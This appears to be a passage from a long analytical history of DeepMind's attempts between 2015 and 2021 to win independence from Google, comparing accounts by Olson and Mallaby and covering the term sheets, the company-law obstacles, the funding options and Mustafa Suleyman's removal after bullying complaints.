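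### Page's term sheet

Mallaby writes that Don Harrison, Google's head of corporate development, suggested a separate company to the founders in 2015. Olson writes in *Supremacy* that Google's executives proposed it more than two years after the sale, which means 2016 at the earliest. Both accounts could easily be true, with Harrison raising the idea in 2015 and Google formally proposing it some months later. Either way, the suggestion committed Google to very little, because Alphabet would still have owned every share.

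Hassabis then negotiated with Page, and after five rounds they had a term sheet in the summer of 2016. Five rounds suggest that both sides took the talks seriously. If Page had only wanted to keep Hassabis happy, he could have agreed to everything at the first meeting and left the lawyers to slow it down. His agreement also mattered more than anyone else's, because he ran Alphabet and, with Brin, controlled a majority of the shareholders' votes.

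In the summer of 2016, DeepMind's founders had a written commitment from Page, the most powerful man in the group, but he was free to abandon it. DeepMind was also still part of Google, which Pichai now ran, and he would lose the laboratory if it left. His objections a few months later suggest that Page and Hassabis had settled their terms without first securing his support.

### Pichai's objection

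The 2016 terms lasted a few months. On 21 November Drummond, Alphabet's chief legal officer, raised "concerns" (quoted by Mallaby), and four days later Pichai called.

Pichai objected that Google needed its AI scientists, and no redrafting could have met that objection, because every version of the plan would have taken away Google's most famous AI laboratory. A wider licence or an extra board seat would have made the loss easier to bear but would not have prevented it. Better drafting can often resolve lawyers' concerns, such as those about tax or directors' duties.

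Olson and Mallaby agree that Google's executives dropped the first plan, which would have made DeepMind an Alphabet company, because AI, and DeepMind with it, had become more important to the business than ever. This explanation fits what Pichai was saying in public that year, so it is one of the better-established points in the story.

According to Olson, Google's executives reassured the founders and promised to look for a compromise, which gave the founders a sense of déjà vu. Google had promised them an ethics board in 2014, and it had come to very little.

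The two sides met in January 2017, and Pichai proposed his split between the Applied division and the researchers. This was some progress for the founders, because Pichai had opposed letting Google's AI scientists go and was now suggesting terms on which many of them could leave. But he was offering to move only part of DeepMind, while Page had been willing the previous summer to move all of it. Pichai's proposal also didn't commit Google to anything until the financial terms and voting rights were put in writing.

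While these talks went on, Google wanted to bring its search engine back to mainland China, having pulled it out in 2010. Olson reports that its executives hoped AlphaGo could help by playing the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in China. Former employees told her that Hassabis was uneasy, because a win would show people another machine crushing a human and a loss would end the excitement from Seoul. He proposed to Pichai, as a compromise, that they use a new version that ran on a single computer with a Google chip, so that DeepMind could present the match as a test of a new system. Pichai agreed. AlphaGo won all three games in May 2017, but the Chinese authorities blocked nearly all coverage, and Google made no progress toward returning.

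The match did not help Google in China, but Olson thinks it showed Alphabet once more how valuable DeepMind was. Throughout the talks, Hassabis needed successes to show that DeepMind deserved to run itself, but each success also gave Google a better reason to keep it.

### The announcement at Aviemore

A few weeks after the match, the founders took their staff to Aviemore, a resort in the Scottish Highlands, where DeepMind had hired a hotel and conference centre. They presented the global interest company as something that was going to happen and told employees that the separation would be complete by September.

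Ten days later, according to Mallaby, the draft agreement came back with Google's changes marked on it. This is an ordinary stage in a commercial negotiation, and it shows that Google was still working on the deal, which counts against the idea that the talks were purely for show. It also shows that the founders had announced the separation to hundreds of people before Google had agreed to the text. They had misled anyone who left Aviemore thinking the matter was settled, though they may have misled themselves too. Olson says Hassabis was firmly convinced that the plan would succeed.

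The founders may also have had a tactical reason to tell staff early. Once the whole laboratory expected independence, Google could not refuse it without disappointing the researchers it most wanted to keep. No source reports that the founders reasoned this way, but Hassabis had been a serious chess player and probably saw the advantage.

DeepMind employees were told to keep the plan secret, even from one another in the office. Olson reports that staff sometimes had to use a code name for it, such as "watermelon", or discuss it only on encrypted apps such as Signal. Some managers advised them not to mention it on Google services, including Gmail. Researchers attributed the secrecy to concern that someone might misuse their technology.

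A simpler explanation for the advice about Gmail is that the founders were negotiating with the company that ran their email. Code names and secrecy are normal in any large deal involving a listed company, so the watermelon code name proves nothing. But people who believe the other side has already agreed seldom bother to keep their messages off its servers. Whatever the founders said on stage, some of DeepMind's managers seem to have thought they still had a lot to hide from Google.

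September was the first of several deadlines. Hassabis and other leaders kept telling employees that the separation would happen "in six months", but each time the six months passed without it. Olson writes that engineers began to doubt it would ever happen.

### Where the accounts disagree

Olson and Mallaby describe recognisably the same negotiation, but they differ on some of the dates and on the order of the main events.

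| Event | Olson | Mallaby |
|---|---|---|
| Google suggests a separate Alphabet company | More than two years after the sale, so 2016 or later | 2015 |
| Retreat in Scotland | May 2017 | June 2017 |
| Staff at the retreat | More than 300 | About 500 |
| $15 billion term sheet | Before the retreat | 2018, after a presentation to Alphabet's board |

Mallaby is almost certainly right that the retreat took place in June. Olson's own account supports this, because she places the retreat a few weeks after the match against Ke Jie, which ended on 27 May 2017. The difference in attendance figures matters less. "More than 300" is literally true of 500 people, although it would be a strange way to describe them, and Olson's and Mallaby's sources may have been guessing at the size of the crowd.

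Whether Google signed the term sheet before or after the retreat matters much more. If Olson is right, Google had already signed a term sheet for ten years of funding when the founders announced the separation in Scotland. Their confidence was then reasonable, and Google later backed out of something it had signed. In Mallaby's account, the founders had Page's lapsed term sheet and Pichai's proposal when they made the announcement, and Google did not sign until the following year.

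Mallaby's order seems more likely. He dates some exchanges to the day, which suggests that he or his sources had emails or diaries, while Olson's chronology is loose around this point. In listing the new company's proposed board members, she calls Pichai Google's head of products, but he gave up that job in 2015, before the Alphabet-company proposal, which she places first. One detail favours her order. She writes that Pichai became Alphabet's chief executive a few years after he signed, and he took that post in December 2019, less than two years after the signing date that Mallaby's account implies.

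Both accounts could also be partly right. Google may have put some terms in writing in early 2017, after Pichai suggested the split, and then signed a fuller version that included the money in 2018. Someone who remembered the negotiation only vaguely could easily have conflated the two.

There is stronger evidence that a term sheet was signed than there is for its date, since Olson's source knew the document. It is less certain that Pichai signed it in person, because Olson relies on what Hassabis told colleagues. She writes that he mentioned it several times, with evident pleasure, as proof that Google was serious this time. Hassabis was also one of Mallaby's main sources, so the two books may not be independent on this point. Nobody at Google has confirmed it.

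### The 2018 term sheet

In Mallaby's account, Alphabet's board saw a presentation of the plan in early 2018, which took the talks further than they had gone before. Executives who only want to humour a subsidiary have little reason to take up the directors' time with a deal they mean to abandon. Page, Brin and Pichai all sat on the board, so the presentation brought together the people who had disagreed in 2016.

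Google then signed a term sheet that named a sum of money, and its board had heard a presentation on the plan. If a deal was ever close, it was in these weeks. But Google was not yet bound to the plan, because the board presentation was not a vote and lawyers would still have had to turn the term sheet into a contract that settled everything the founders had left vague.

In April 2018 John Giannandrea, who ran search and AI at Google, left to join Apple. Google promoted Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, to lead its AI work. Mallaby writes that the deal collapsed after that.

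It is not clear why one manager's departure had this effect, but there are at least two plausible reasons. Google had just lost its head of AI to a competitor, and giving up its London laboratory within weeks would have looked careless to investors and to its own engineers. Dean's promotion to head of AI may also have mattered, because he had little reason to welcome the plan. Google Brain competed with DeepMind for researchers, computers and credit, and Google was now proposing to pay DeepMind $1.5 billion a year to become an organization he would not control.

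That spring, thousands of Google employees were also protesting against Project Maven, a military drone contract, and in June Google announced that it would not renew it. Executives who had just lost this fight with their own staff had a new reason to be wary of a laboratory with the legal right to turn work down. No source connects the protests with the collapse of the deal. But so much happened in those three months that it is hard to be confident the personnel change caused the collapse just because it came first.

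The collapse also shows how weak the agreement had been, since a contract would have survived the departure of a man who was neither a founder of DeepMind nor the head of Google.

### Three years with little evidence

The talks continued, at least in name, for another three years, but almost nothing is known about them. Mallaby gives exact days for November 2016, but no dated offer or counter-offer is known between the middle of 2018 and April 2021. The available evidence concerns DeepMind's wider relations with Google and mostly points towards closer ties.

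The first sign came in November 2018. News broke on 8 November that Google was creating a health division, and five days later it was announced that DeepMind's health team would join it. Hodson found through freedom of information requests that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals only three days' notice. DeepMind would not tell him when discussions about the move had begun, but said everyone agreed it made sense.

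The health team was part of the Applied division, which Pichai's early 2017 proposal would have moved into Google. So Google was now taking a large part of what the split would have given it, while the researchers had not received their separate company in return. This left the founders with less to offer in negotiations. Google may not have planned that, since there were ordinary reasons to put its scattered health projects under one manager.

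In early 2019, Hodson wrote that the question of who controlled DeepMind was "coming to a crunch point", because the founders and early employees were approaching the end of their earn-out, the period they had to stay to collect all their money from the sale. A source close to the company suggested to him that Alphabet had pushed back the end of the founders' earn-out by two years.

If that is right, the new dates would have fallen in about 2021, the year the talks ended. This is weak evidence that Google kept the founders hopeful until then, because it rests on one anonymous source and a rough coincidence of dates. Founders can also leave more easily once an earn-out ends, so if Google was using the talks to keep them, it had reason to continue a little longer. Hodson himself thought money was unlikely to decide what Hassabis did.

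DeepMind's corporate structure changed in the same year. According to Companies House, the British company register, a new company called DeepMind Holdings Limited replaced Alphabet as the registered controller of DeepMind Technologies Limited on 4 November 2019. The new company held at least 75% of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors.

Alphabet still owned the whole chain of companies after the change, and its control was no weaker. The new holding company could have been preparation for a spin-out, because it would have given trustees a single company to take charge of, with the rest of DeepMind underneath it. But groups also set up holding companies for tax, accounting and other routine reasons, and the register does not include a reason for this one. Google waived DeepMind's loan that year too, so the new company may have been part of the same effort to tidy up DeepMind's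 finances.

A month later, Page, who had been the executive most open to the founders' plan, stepped down. Sundar Pichai, who had objected to the plan in 2016, now ran both Google and Alphabet.

DeepMind's accounts show that its revenue rose from £102.8 million in 2018 to £265.5 million in 2019, Bloomberg reported in December 2020. Its customers were other Alphabet companies, so DeepMind was doing much more business with the group it was trying to leave. It still lost £476.6 million that year, and its parent agreed to keep funding it for at least another year.

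Such promises usually last a year, because the directors of a British company have to judge whether it can pay its bills for at least the next twelve months. A one-year promise therefore doesn't rule out that the two sides were still discussing something longer. But if Google had bound itself to ten years of funding, DeepMind would hardly have needed it. So at the end of 2020, the $15 billion was almost certainly still a proposal at most.

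Singh, citing Olson's newspaper report, writes that Hassabis told employees on a video call in late April 2021 that the negotiations had failed. Singh also writes that Alphabet called off the talks that month. But *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* gives a date only for the announcement to staff, and Google could have decided well before then. By April 2021, Pichai had been in sole charge for sixteen months, and there is no sign that he revived the 2018 terms during that time.

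### Whether Google was ever going to agree

This history can be read as a long deception, in which Google let DeepMind's scientists believe that the independence they wanted was coming, then withdrew every time the paperwork became serious. It backed away from Page's terms in November 2016 and from its own signed term sheet in 2018, and the six-month deadlines kept slipping. Meanwhile DeepMind's researchers stayed, published famous results and improved Google's products. Delay did Google very little harm and may have saved it from a wave of resignations.

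The problem with this reading is that Google did more than a deception would have required. If it only wanted to delay, Page had no need to go through five rounds with Hassabis, and the company had no need to put a false plan before its own directors. The tactic would also have been risky, because several hundred scientists might have left if Google raised their hopes and then disappointed them, although Google could reply that the founders, and not its own executives, had made the promises at Aviemore. No published email or testimony shows anyone at Google describing the talks as a way to keep staff. The delay did help to keep them, but this doesn't show that anyone intended it to.

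The opposite reading is that a real deal existed in 2018 and Google lost it by accident. Two executives shared authority over DeepMind. Page could offer it independence, but Pichai ran the company it would be leaving, and getting both to agree took until early 2018. Then Giannandrea left, the deal fell through, and nobody revived it. Large companies are more often disorganized than deceitful, and this reading also fits the board presentation and the signature much better than deception does.

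But if the deal failed by accident, the two sides should have been able to repair it. They kept talking for three years after Giannandrea's departure, long enough to revive terms they had already signed. Divided authority cannot explain the failure after December 2019 either, because Pichai had full authority from then on. If he had wanted the 2018 deal and only Google's internal politics had stood in the way, he could have taken it back to the board himself in 2020. A defender of this reading could fairly answer that the pandemic and early signs of what language models might be worth had changed circumstances by then, but that would mean Google no longer wanted the deal.

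Page's role complicates both readings. Pichai reported to him, so Page could have overruled Pichai's objection in 2016 or 2018 if he had been determined to free DeepMind. He did not, so authority was divided partly because he allowed it. According to Olson, Page had stepped back from daily management to spend time on philanthropy and projects such as flying cars. He seems to have liked the idea of an independent DeepMind, but not enough to fight Pichai, whom he had chosen to run Google.

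The most likely explanation is that Google's leaders never shared a single intention. Page was willing to make a deal but did not insist on one. Pichai was ready to explore a deal and even to sign an outline of one, but that did not mean he was ready to give up the laboratory. He had objected in November 2016 because AI mattered too much to Google's business, and that reason grew stronger every year. A final contract would have required him to act against it permanently. An agreement was therefore closest in the spring of 2018, but it probably would have failed at the contract stage even if Giannandrea had stayed.

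DeepMind caused some of the delay itself by changing its plan between 2015 and 2018, from a separate Alphabet company to a split and then to the global interest company. Each change made more work for the lawyers and gave Google more time to reconsider. A simpler proposal in the summer of 2016, when Page had just agreed to terms and Pichai had not yet objected, might have had a better chance than any of the later, more ambitious ones.

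### The documents that would settle it

The dates on the two term sheets would show whether Google promised the $15 billion before or after Aviemore, and the signatures would show whether Pichai himself signed. Term sheets also often list conditions. If the 2018 document made the agreement depend on a later vote by Alphabet's board, Google could still have withdrawn easily.

The draft that Google returned ten days after Aviemore would be better evidence of its intentions. If Google's lawyers corrected the tax clauses and argued over the scope of the licence, the company was probably trying to reach a deal. If they struck out the trustees' powers or restored Alphabet's right to dismiss directors, Google rejected the main point of the plan in the summer of 2017, whatever it signed afterwards.

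Internal emails from two periods would also help. Those from November 2016 would show whether Pichai knew about Page's terms before he objected to them. Those from April to June 2018 would show who stopped the deal and what part, if any, Dean played. A message from either period about how to stop researchers from leaving while the talks dragged on would be strong evidence for the first reading. Historians know a good deal about OpenAI's early quarrels because Musk's lawsuit made its founders' emails public, but DeepMind could hardly have sued the company that appointed its directors.

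The minutes of the Alphabet board meeting in early 2018 would be the most valuable evidence. If the directors voted to approve the separation, Google had decided to let DeepMind go and later changed its mind. If they only heard a presentation, the founders were never as close to an agreement as they believed.

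## What bargaining power DeepMind had

Google had little reason to sign a binding contract with DeepMind unless refusing would hurt it. DeepMind had almost no legal leverage, because Alphabet held all its shares. Its researchers had much more, because they could resign. In late 2016 the founders began planning to leave with their staff and start again with outside funding.

### What a sole shareholder can undo

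Section 168 of the Companies Act 2006 would have let Alphabet dismiss a 3-3-3 board. Anyone proposing a dismissal has to give special notice, but that only delays the vote.

Writing the board into DeepMind's articles would not have stopped Alphabet from abolishing it. Alphabet had more than the three-quarters majority that section 21, *Alteration of articles*, and section 283, *Special resolutions*, require for a change. The founders could have tried to make the article harder to change, which lawyers call entrenchment, for instance by requiring the trustees' consent to abolish the board. But under section 22, in *A company's constitution*, the members can still change an entrenched article if they all agree, so, as ACCA explains, no company can make an article permanent. Alphabet was DeepMind's only member and could have made the change alone.

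If the trustees had held even one share, Alphabet could not have changed an entrenched article without them. The share could also have protected the directors from dismissal. A company can issue shares with extra votes that let a director who holds them block a motion for his own removal, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles. Suppose Alphabet had owned 100 ordinary shares and the trustees one share that carried 101 votes on any motion to dismiss a director. The trustees could have blocked every dismissal, and Alphabet would still have owned about 99% of the company. The founders could easily have drafted the terms of such a share, but only Alphabet could issue it.

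Alphabet could instead have kept every share and made its promises in a contract. Under the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*, someone who is not a party to a contract can enforce a term of it if the contract says so. The contract can identify that person by description, so it could have covered trustees not yet appointed. But section 6 of the Act excludes a company's constitution, so trustees without shares could not have sued over a breach if the ban on military work had been in DeepMind's articles. They could have sued if Alphabet had made the same promise in a separate contract that named them. They would have needed a court order to stop the work rather than damages, since they would have lost no money themselves.

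Once Google bought DeepMind, it controlled both parties to the 2014 Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, and a company does not usually sue its owner. The agreement could have bound Google in practice only if the founders or the outside members of the Ethics Board could enforce it in their own names. The barristers who drafted it may well have provided for this.

If DeepMind had become a charitable company, Alphabet could not have changed its purposes without approval from the regulator, the Charity Commission. However, a charity has to work only for the public benefit, which would have been hard to reconcile with an exclusive licence for Google.

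Alphabet once had a DeepMind company limited by guarantee. According to Menna's company data page, *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*, it was formed on 30 August 2019 under Alphabet's control, and DeepMind Holdings took control that November. A liquidator began winding it up in June 2023, and it ceased to exist in March 2025. The company may have had nothing to do with the founders' plan, and it was no more independent than DeepMind's other companies.

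DeepMind Holdings' directors took office that same day in August 2019. Companies House's *DEEPMIND HOLDINGS LIMITED* lists only two, an attorney at Google's New York address and a regional controller in Dublin. Groups often appoint lawyers and accountants to such boards, and Hassabis continued to run the laboratory. But while the founders were still negotiating for three seats out of nine, none of them sat on the board of the company that held DeepMind's shares.

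### What the staff could take with them

Google could not force anyone to work for it, so the founders' real alternative was to leave DeepMind and build another laboratory. Researchers who left could take everything they knew about building AlphaGo, but they would have had to leave behind AlphaGo itself, along with DeepMind's code, patents and other trained systems. Under British law an employer normally owns what its staff invent or write as part of their jobs, so this work belonged to DeepMind, which Alphabet owned.

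DeepMind also transferred some intellectual property in October 2019. City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses* describes the transfer as part of the health team's move to Google, so it may have covered little beyond the health work. The transfer did not change who ultimately owned the technology.

The staff's contracts contained non-compete clauses, which stop people from working for a rival for a time after they leave, and non-solicitation clauses, which stop them from recruiting former colleagues. A single researcher who wanted to join Facebook could wait out a non-compete. The non-solicitation clauses were a bigger obstacle to a plan that depended on hundreds of people leaving together, because Hassabis could not have asked anyone to follow him if he resigned. English courts have sometimes issued orders against whole teams that secretly arranged to leave for a competitor.

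If the dispute reached court, DeepMind's side planned to argue that the public interest was in its favour. The argument had some basis in English law, because courts will not enforce a non-compete clause that goes further than the employer reasonably needs, and they can also consider harm to the public. But judges usually decide these cases on whether the clause's duration and scope are reasonable. To win on the public interest, the founders would have had to persuade a judge in about 2017 that AGI was likely enough, and Google's control of it dangerous enough, to excuse a breach of contract. Even then they would have won only the right to work elsewhere, and Google would have kept the code.

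The argument was probably more useful as a way to embarrass Google. Even if Google had won the case, it would have had to explain in open court why it should control AGI without the independent oversight it had promised when it bought DeepMind.

### The plan to walk away

DeepMind's founders hoped to collect pledges of $5 billion, which would pay for an independent laboratory for five years. Mallaby dates the plan to late 2016, around the time Pichai objected to Page's terms.

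Reid Hoffman, who had attended the ethics board's meeting at SpaceX, committed $1 billion in January 2017 at a conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California. He had recently made a great deal of money from Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn, completed a month earlier. The founders also hoped for money from Joe Tsai, a co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, but he later refused.

Hoffman's pledge of $1 billion was a fifth of the target. It was a remarkable sum for one person to offer a laboratory that did not exist, and it must have made the plan feel much more real to the founders. But the pledge could still fall through, and the founders had another $4 billion to raise. Very few people could have given another billion. Several of those who could had made their fortunes at companies that competed with Google, and a laboratory that depended on them would have needed protection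 from them too.

Axios, summarising Mallaby's book, reports that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to push Google to let DeepMind go. These advisers chose never to threaten Google openly with a walkout. An open threat would have turned a negotiation with a sympathetic Page into a fight, and Google could have responded by dismissing the founders, offering bonuses to the researchers it most wanted to keep, or going to court before anyone had left.

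Keeping quiet also seriously weakened the founders' bargaining position. They could not set Google a deadline without saying what would happen when it passed, so Google lost nothing when the founders' six-month targets slipped.

The people behind the plan also disagreed over whether DeepMind should leave. Staying meant trusting Google, which had already let the ethics board lapse. But if DeepMind left, it would lose years of work and the use of Google's computers, face a lawsuit, and rely on a promise from Hoffman, with no certainty that most of the researchers would come. Leaving might also have set DeepMind back a year or two while rivals advanced, a delay that was easier to accept for someone who cared most about control than for someone whose main aim was to build AGI first.

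### Whether $5 billion was enough

The $5 billion would have provided $1 billion a year for five years. Google's later term sheet offered $1.5 billion a year for ten years, three times as much in total, and would have let DeepMind keep its code and machines.

The table shows DeepMind's after-tax losses from its filed accounts. The 2017 figure is higher than the £282 million Hodson reported because his figure was before tax. The dollar figures use rough average exchange rates for each year.

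| Year | Revenue | Costs | Costs in dollars | Loss or profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £40m | £164m | $0.2bn | £94m loss |
| 2017 | £54m | £334m | $0.4bn | £302m loss |
| 2018 | £103m | about £570m | $0.8bn | £470m loss |
| 2019 | £266m | £717m | $0.9bn | £477m loss |
| 2020 | £826m | £780m | $1.0bn | £44m profit |

The costs for 2016 and 2017 come from Business Insider, and those for 2019 and 2020 from TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google's business* (2021). The 2018 cost is an estimate, calculated by adding that year's loss to its revenue. The 2016 loss comes from City A.M.'s *Google's DeepMind tripled its multimillion pound spending on artificial intelligence tech talent*, and the 2017 and 2018 losses come from Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*.

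If DeepMind had left Google, it would have had to cover all its costs, not just its losses, because it would also have lost its customer. Those costs came to about $3.1 billion from 2017 to 2020. The full $5 billion would have covered all four years without any revenue and left nearly $2 billion for the fifth. Hoffman's $1 billion alone would have lasted until about the autumn of 2018.

So the target was sensible, and the founders seem to have allowed for growth. But DeepMind's accounts reflect what other Alphabet companies charged it for computing, and an outsider might have paid more. Researchers who left would also have given up Google shares they had not yet received, and the new laboratory would have had to compensate many of them. These costs could have used up much of the spare money, though probably not all of it.

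At the rate of OpenAI's projected $14 billion loss for 2026, the same $5 billion would last a little over four months, and Hoffman's share would last 26 days. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's loss is net of revenue and includes the cost of serving users as well as training models. Even so, a group of rich individuals could have paid for a leading AI laboratory in 2017, but today they could not do so for long without selling a product or bringing in much larger investors. The founders' outside option therefore weakened as the talks went on.

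### Alphabet as customer and lender

Alphabet paid nearly all of DeepMind's costs in these years, partly as its customer and partly as its lender. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reported that all of DeepMind's 2016 revenue came from work for other Alphabet companies.

Loans covered much of the rest. At the end of 2018 DeepMind had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, including £883 million owed to Alphabet, according to City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. The debt to Alphabet was more than eight times DeepMind's revenue for the year, so DeepMind could not have repaid it without its parent's help. It was also slightly more than Hoffman's entire pledge at the exchange rate of the time. Staff could have resigned without taking on any of this debt, but to take DeepMind itself out of Alphabet, the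 founders would have had to ask Alphabet to forgive or refinance the loan.

The loan waiver that Bloomberg reported for 2019 did much more for DeepMind's accounts than for its independence, because the laboratory kept losing money and needed new funding from Google. Google also gave up little by waiving the loan, since it owned DeepMind.

DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, when its revenue rose by about £560 million and its costs by only £63 million. This made it look able to support itself, but ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* noted that it sold only to other Google companies and had not given a specific reason for the jump in revenue. According to TechTalks, if DeepMind had found a way to make money, it had done so by tying itself to Google's products and business model.

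Alphabet owned both the buyer and the seller in these sales, so it could largely decide whether DeepMind made a profit, and that profit would have disappeared as soon as Google stopped buying. The accounts don't show whether Google's engineers were getting £826 million worth of work or the group had simply changed how it paid for research. If the work was worth that much, DeepMind had become more valuable to Google and harder for Pichai to let go. But the profit was almost no evidence of whether DeepMind could survive alone if only the payment arrangement had changed.

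This dependence later became complete. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, all of its £1,325 million turnover came from other companies in the group, which paid it for research and development. Google LLC promised to support it for at least another twelve months. Other Alphabet companies directly employ its workforce, so DeepMind Technologies now has no employees of its own.

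### Health savings and financial trading

The founders knew they needed another source of income. One hope was health care, where DeepMind might have earned a share of the money its software saved hospitals. For example, if a warning system helped doctors treat kidney failure early, patients would spend fewer days in intensive care, and the hospital could pay DeepMind out of the savings.

This model depends on proving how much the software saved. Hospitals change their staff and procedures all the time, so they and DeepMind could have argued for years about why costs had fallen. British hospitals are also short of money and slow to buy new technology. Health care had still not produced serious revenue for DeepMind when its health team moved to Google.

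DeepMind also had a team of about twenty people who tried to use AI to trade in financial markets. Trading appealed to a lab that wanted independence because a successful trading system needs no customers or sales staff. Hassabis's researchers were good at games in which a program improves by playing and keeping score. A market is somewhat like such a game, but harder, because other traders copy or counter any strategy that works and nobody can replay the same day a million times.

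To cover DeepMind's costs in 2018, each of the team's twenty members would have had to bring in nearly £29 million. A few trading firms make money on this scale, but they have spent decades building their systems and have large amounts of capital to trade with. DeepMind would have had to get that capital from Alphabet.

Successful trading would not have made the founders independent, because the profits of a wholly owned subsidiary belong to its parent. DeepMind's dividend for 2023 was £175 million, more than the £113 million it earned that year. Alphabet could have taken any trading profits from 2018 as a dividend too. A separate income would have helped DeepMind only after a separation, or during the talks as evidence that it would not always need Google's money.

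### Researchers who could leave

DeepMind's bargaining power came more from its staff than from its finances. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* reported that the best AI researchers could earn more than $1 million a year because Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft also wanted to hire them. DeepMind's spending on staff and related costs rose from £44 million in 2015 to £468 million in 2019, when it came to nearly half a million pounds for each of its roughly 1,000 employees.

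Few others in the world could do the work of DeepMind's researchers, so Google could not have replaced them quickly at any price. If a hundred of them had left, Google would have lost much of what it had bought, regardless of who owned the code. Google had bought DeepMind largely for its staff, so it knew this without any threat from the founders.

But researchers' ability to leave individually did not give DeepMind the power to change its owner. Someone unhappy with DeepMind's governance could move to Facebook, where the governance was no better. The threat of departures would have helped the founders only if a large group had been ready to leave together for a new laboratory, which required money and coordination that the walk-away plan never fully secured. The plan's secrecy made coordination harder, because researchers could not commit to a laboratory they did not know about.

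The plan to rebuild DeepMind outside Google was therefore only moderately credible as a threat. It was financially workable and Hoffman was serious, but the founders still lacked most of the money, faced a lawsuit that could have delayed them for a year or more, and disagreed about whether to leave. Google's executives might reasonably have guessed that Hassabis would stay if they kept talking, and he did.

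It is unclear what the walk-away plan won for DeepMind. Pichai offered to let the research side become a separate company in January 2017, the same month Hoffman made his pledge. The offer looks like a response, but Google may not have known about the pledge, and Pichai already had good reason to worry about losing researchers. The $15 billion term sheet is stronger evidence that Google took the threat of leaving seriously. It offered more money than the founders were trying to raise elsewhere, and Google probably would not have offered that much, along with part of its control, if it thought they had nowhere else to go. But Page had agreed to terms in the summer of 2016, before the plan existed, so Google was willing to negotiate without it.

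The concessions that lasted all left Google in control. It funded DeepMind as the lab's costs more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2020, forgave the lab's debts and let its scientists spend years on problems with no obvious product. Most companies would not have made these concessions. But better pay and more freedom also weakened the founders' position, because they gave researchers less reason to leave and made them more expensive for Hoffman, or anyone else, to hire away.

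## Mustafa Suleyman's removal and its part in the outcome

Mustafa Suleyman was the only founder to leave DeepMind during the talks, and he went to Google. He stopped running the Applied division in the summer of 2019, after staff complained that he bullied them. He had also campaigned harder than his colleagues for independent oversight, which raises the questions of whether the complaints were the real reason for his removal and whether losing him ended the campaign.

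### Salesman and campaigner

Mallaby writes that Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board. Shead reports in *DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman comes out of hiding* (2019) that Suleyman led the company's ethics work as well as Applied.

Suleyman's two jobs were complementary in principle, because Applied's projects could show what an AI company with a public mission could do, but the jobs must often have been awkward to combine. In a podcast conversation with Reid Hoffman, published in January 2022 as Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, he said that Google had been the "only customer" for DeepMind's applied work. He therefore had to persuade Google's product managers to use the technology while asking their bosses to give up control of it.

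Suleyman also had less standing with engineers than Hassabis did. He had studied philosophy and theology at Oxford, dropped out to set up a helpline for young Muslims, and worked for the mayor of London. A source with links to DeepMind told Shead that some of the more technical people at Google saw him as "something of an imposter". One anonymous source is not enough to establish how common that view was, but such a reputation would have made it harder for anyone to win over Google's AI managers.

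### The loss of the health team

Suleyman's largest project was DeepMind Health, which he built into a unit of 100 people. Its first product, Streams, was an app that helped doctors spot patients at risk of acute kidney injury. In July 2017 Britain's data regulator found that the Royal Free Hospital in London had illegally given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records, Turner and Bergen reported. Suleyman apologised.

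The regulator ruled against the hospital about a month after the retreat in Scotland. The ruling still hurt Suleyman, whose case for independence assumed that DeepMind would look after the public better than Google would. Shead wrote that the affair also displeased Google's executives.

Suleyman lost more influence in 2018. He had reportedly planned to move to California that year, but did not. In November Google took over the health team, and he stopped running it day to day. His attempt to sell DeepMind's energy-saving work to National Grid, the electricity network company, also failed.

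Streams did rather better after Suleyman lost control of it. Digital Health's *Google DeepMind co-founder placed on leave ‘until end of the year’* (2019) cited a peer-reviewed paper that found the app had cut the average cost of admitting a patient with acute kidney injury by 17%, a possible saving of about £2,000 per patient. DeepMind had needed this sort of evidence to charge hospitals, but by then the product belonged to Google Health.

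### The leave and the complaints

On 21 August 2019 Turner and Bergen reported that DeepMind had placed Suleyman on leave after controversy over some of his projects. A spokeswoman said he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years". DeepMind told other journalists that the decision was mutual and that it expected him back by the end of the year. Suleyman tweeted the next day that he was taking "personal time for a break to recharge", according to Business Insider.

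Neither Suleyman nor DeepMind mentioned complaints from staff, so outsiders looked for other explanations. Some thought that losing the health team had alienated him. Silicon UK, citing the Financial Times, reported speculation that Google had taken over most of his responsibilities. Shead noted that the founders' earn-out had ended in March 2019, which would have freed Suleyman to leave, although Hodson's source believed that it ran for longer. The theory that he was a casualty of DeepMind's quarrel with Google therefore began to circulate before the public knew about the complaints.

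In January 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing its sources, that DeepMind had taken away most of Suleyman's management duties after employees complained that he bullied them. Google and DeepMind responded in a joint statement, which is quoted in *DeepMind co founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style*, a CNBC report reprinted by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. They said that they had looked into concerns about his management style "with the assistance of an external lawyer", and that he had taken training as a result and was "not managing large teams".

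The companies would not say what the lawyer concluded. The lawyer reportedly found misconduct and wrote a report of about 25 pages. Olson wrote in a later column that DeepMind removed Suleyman from management shortly after an outside law firm made findings against him.

Tech Brew's *After DeepMind’s cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021) summarised more allegations that Insider published that summer. Employees had complained for years of bullying and public humiliation, and at least two incidents had reportedly led to confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each. If the report is right, DeepMind knew of serious grievances, though the settlements do not prove the allegations, since companies sometimes pay to avoid a public fight. Tech Brew also dated the leave to July, so Suleyman may have been away for some weeks before Bloomberg found out.

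A source told CNBC that a member of the panel reviewing DeepMind's health work had received several complaints about Suleyman. Eileen Burbidge, an investor who sat on the panel, said DeepMind had been right to take the claims seriously, but that she had always been "a big fan" of his and still was.

### Suleyman's response

Suleyman told the Journal he had accepted feedback that he "drove people too hard" and that his style was at times "not constructive". He added, "I apologize unequivocally to those who were affected."

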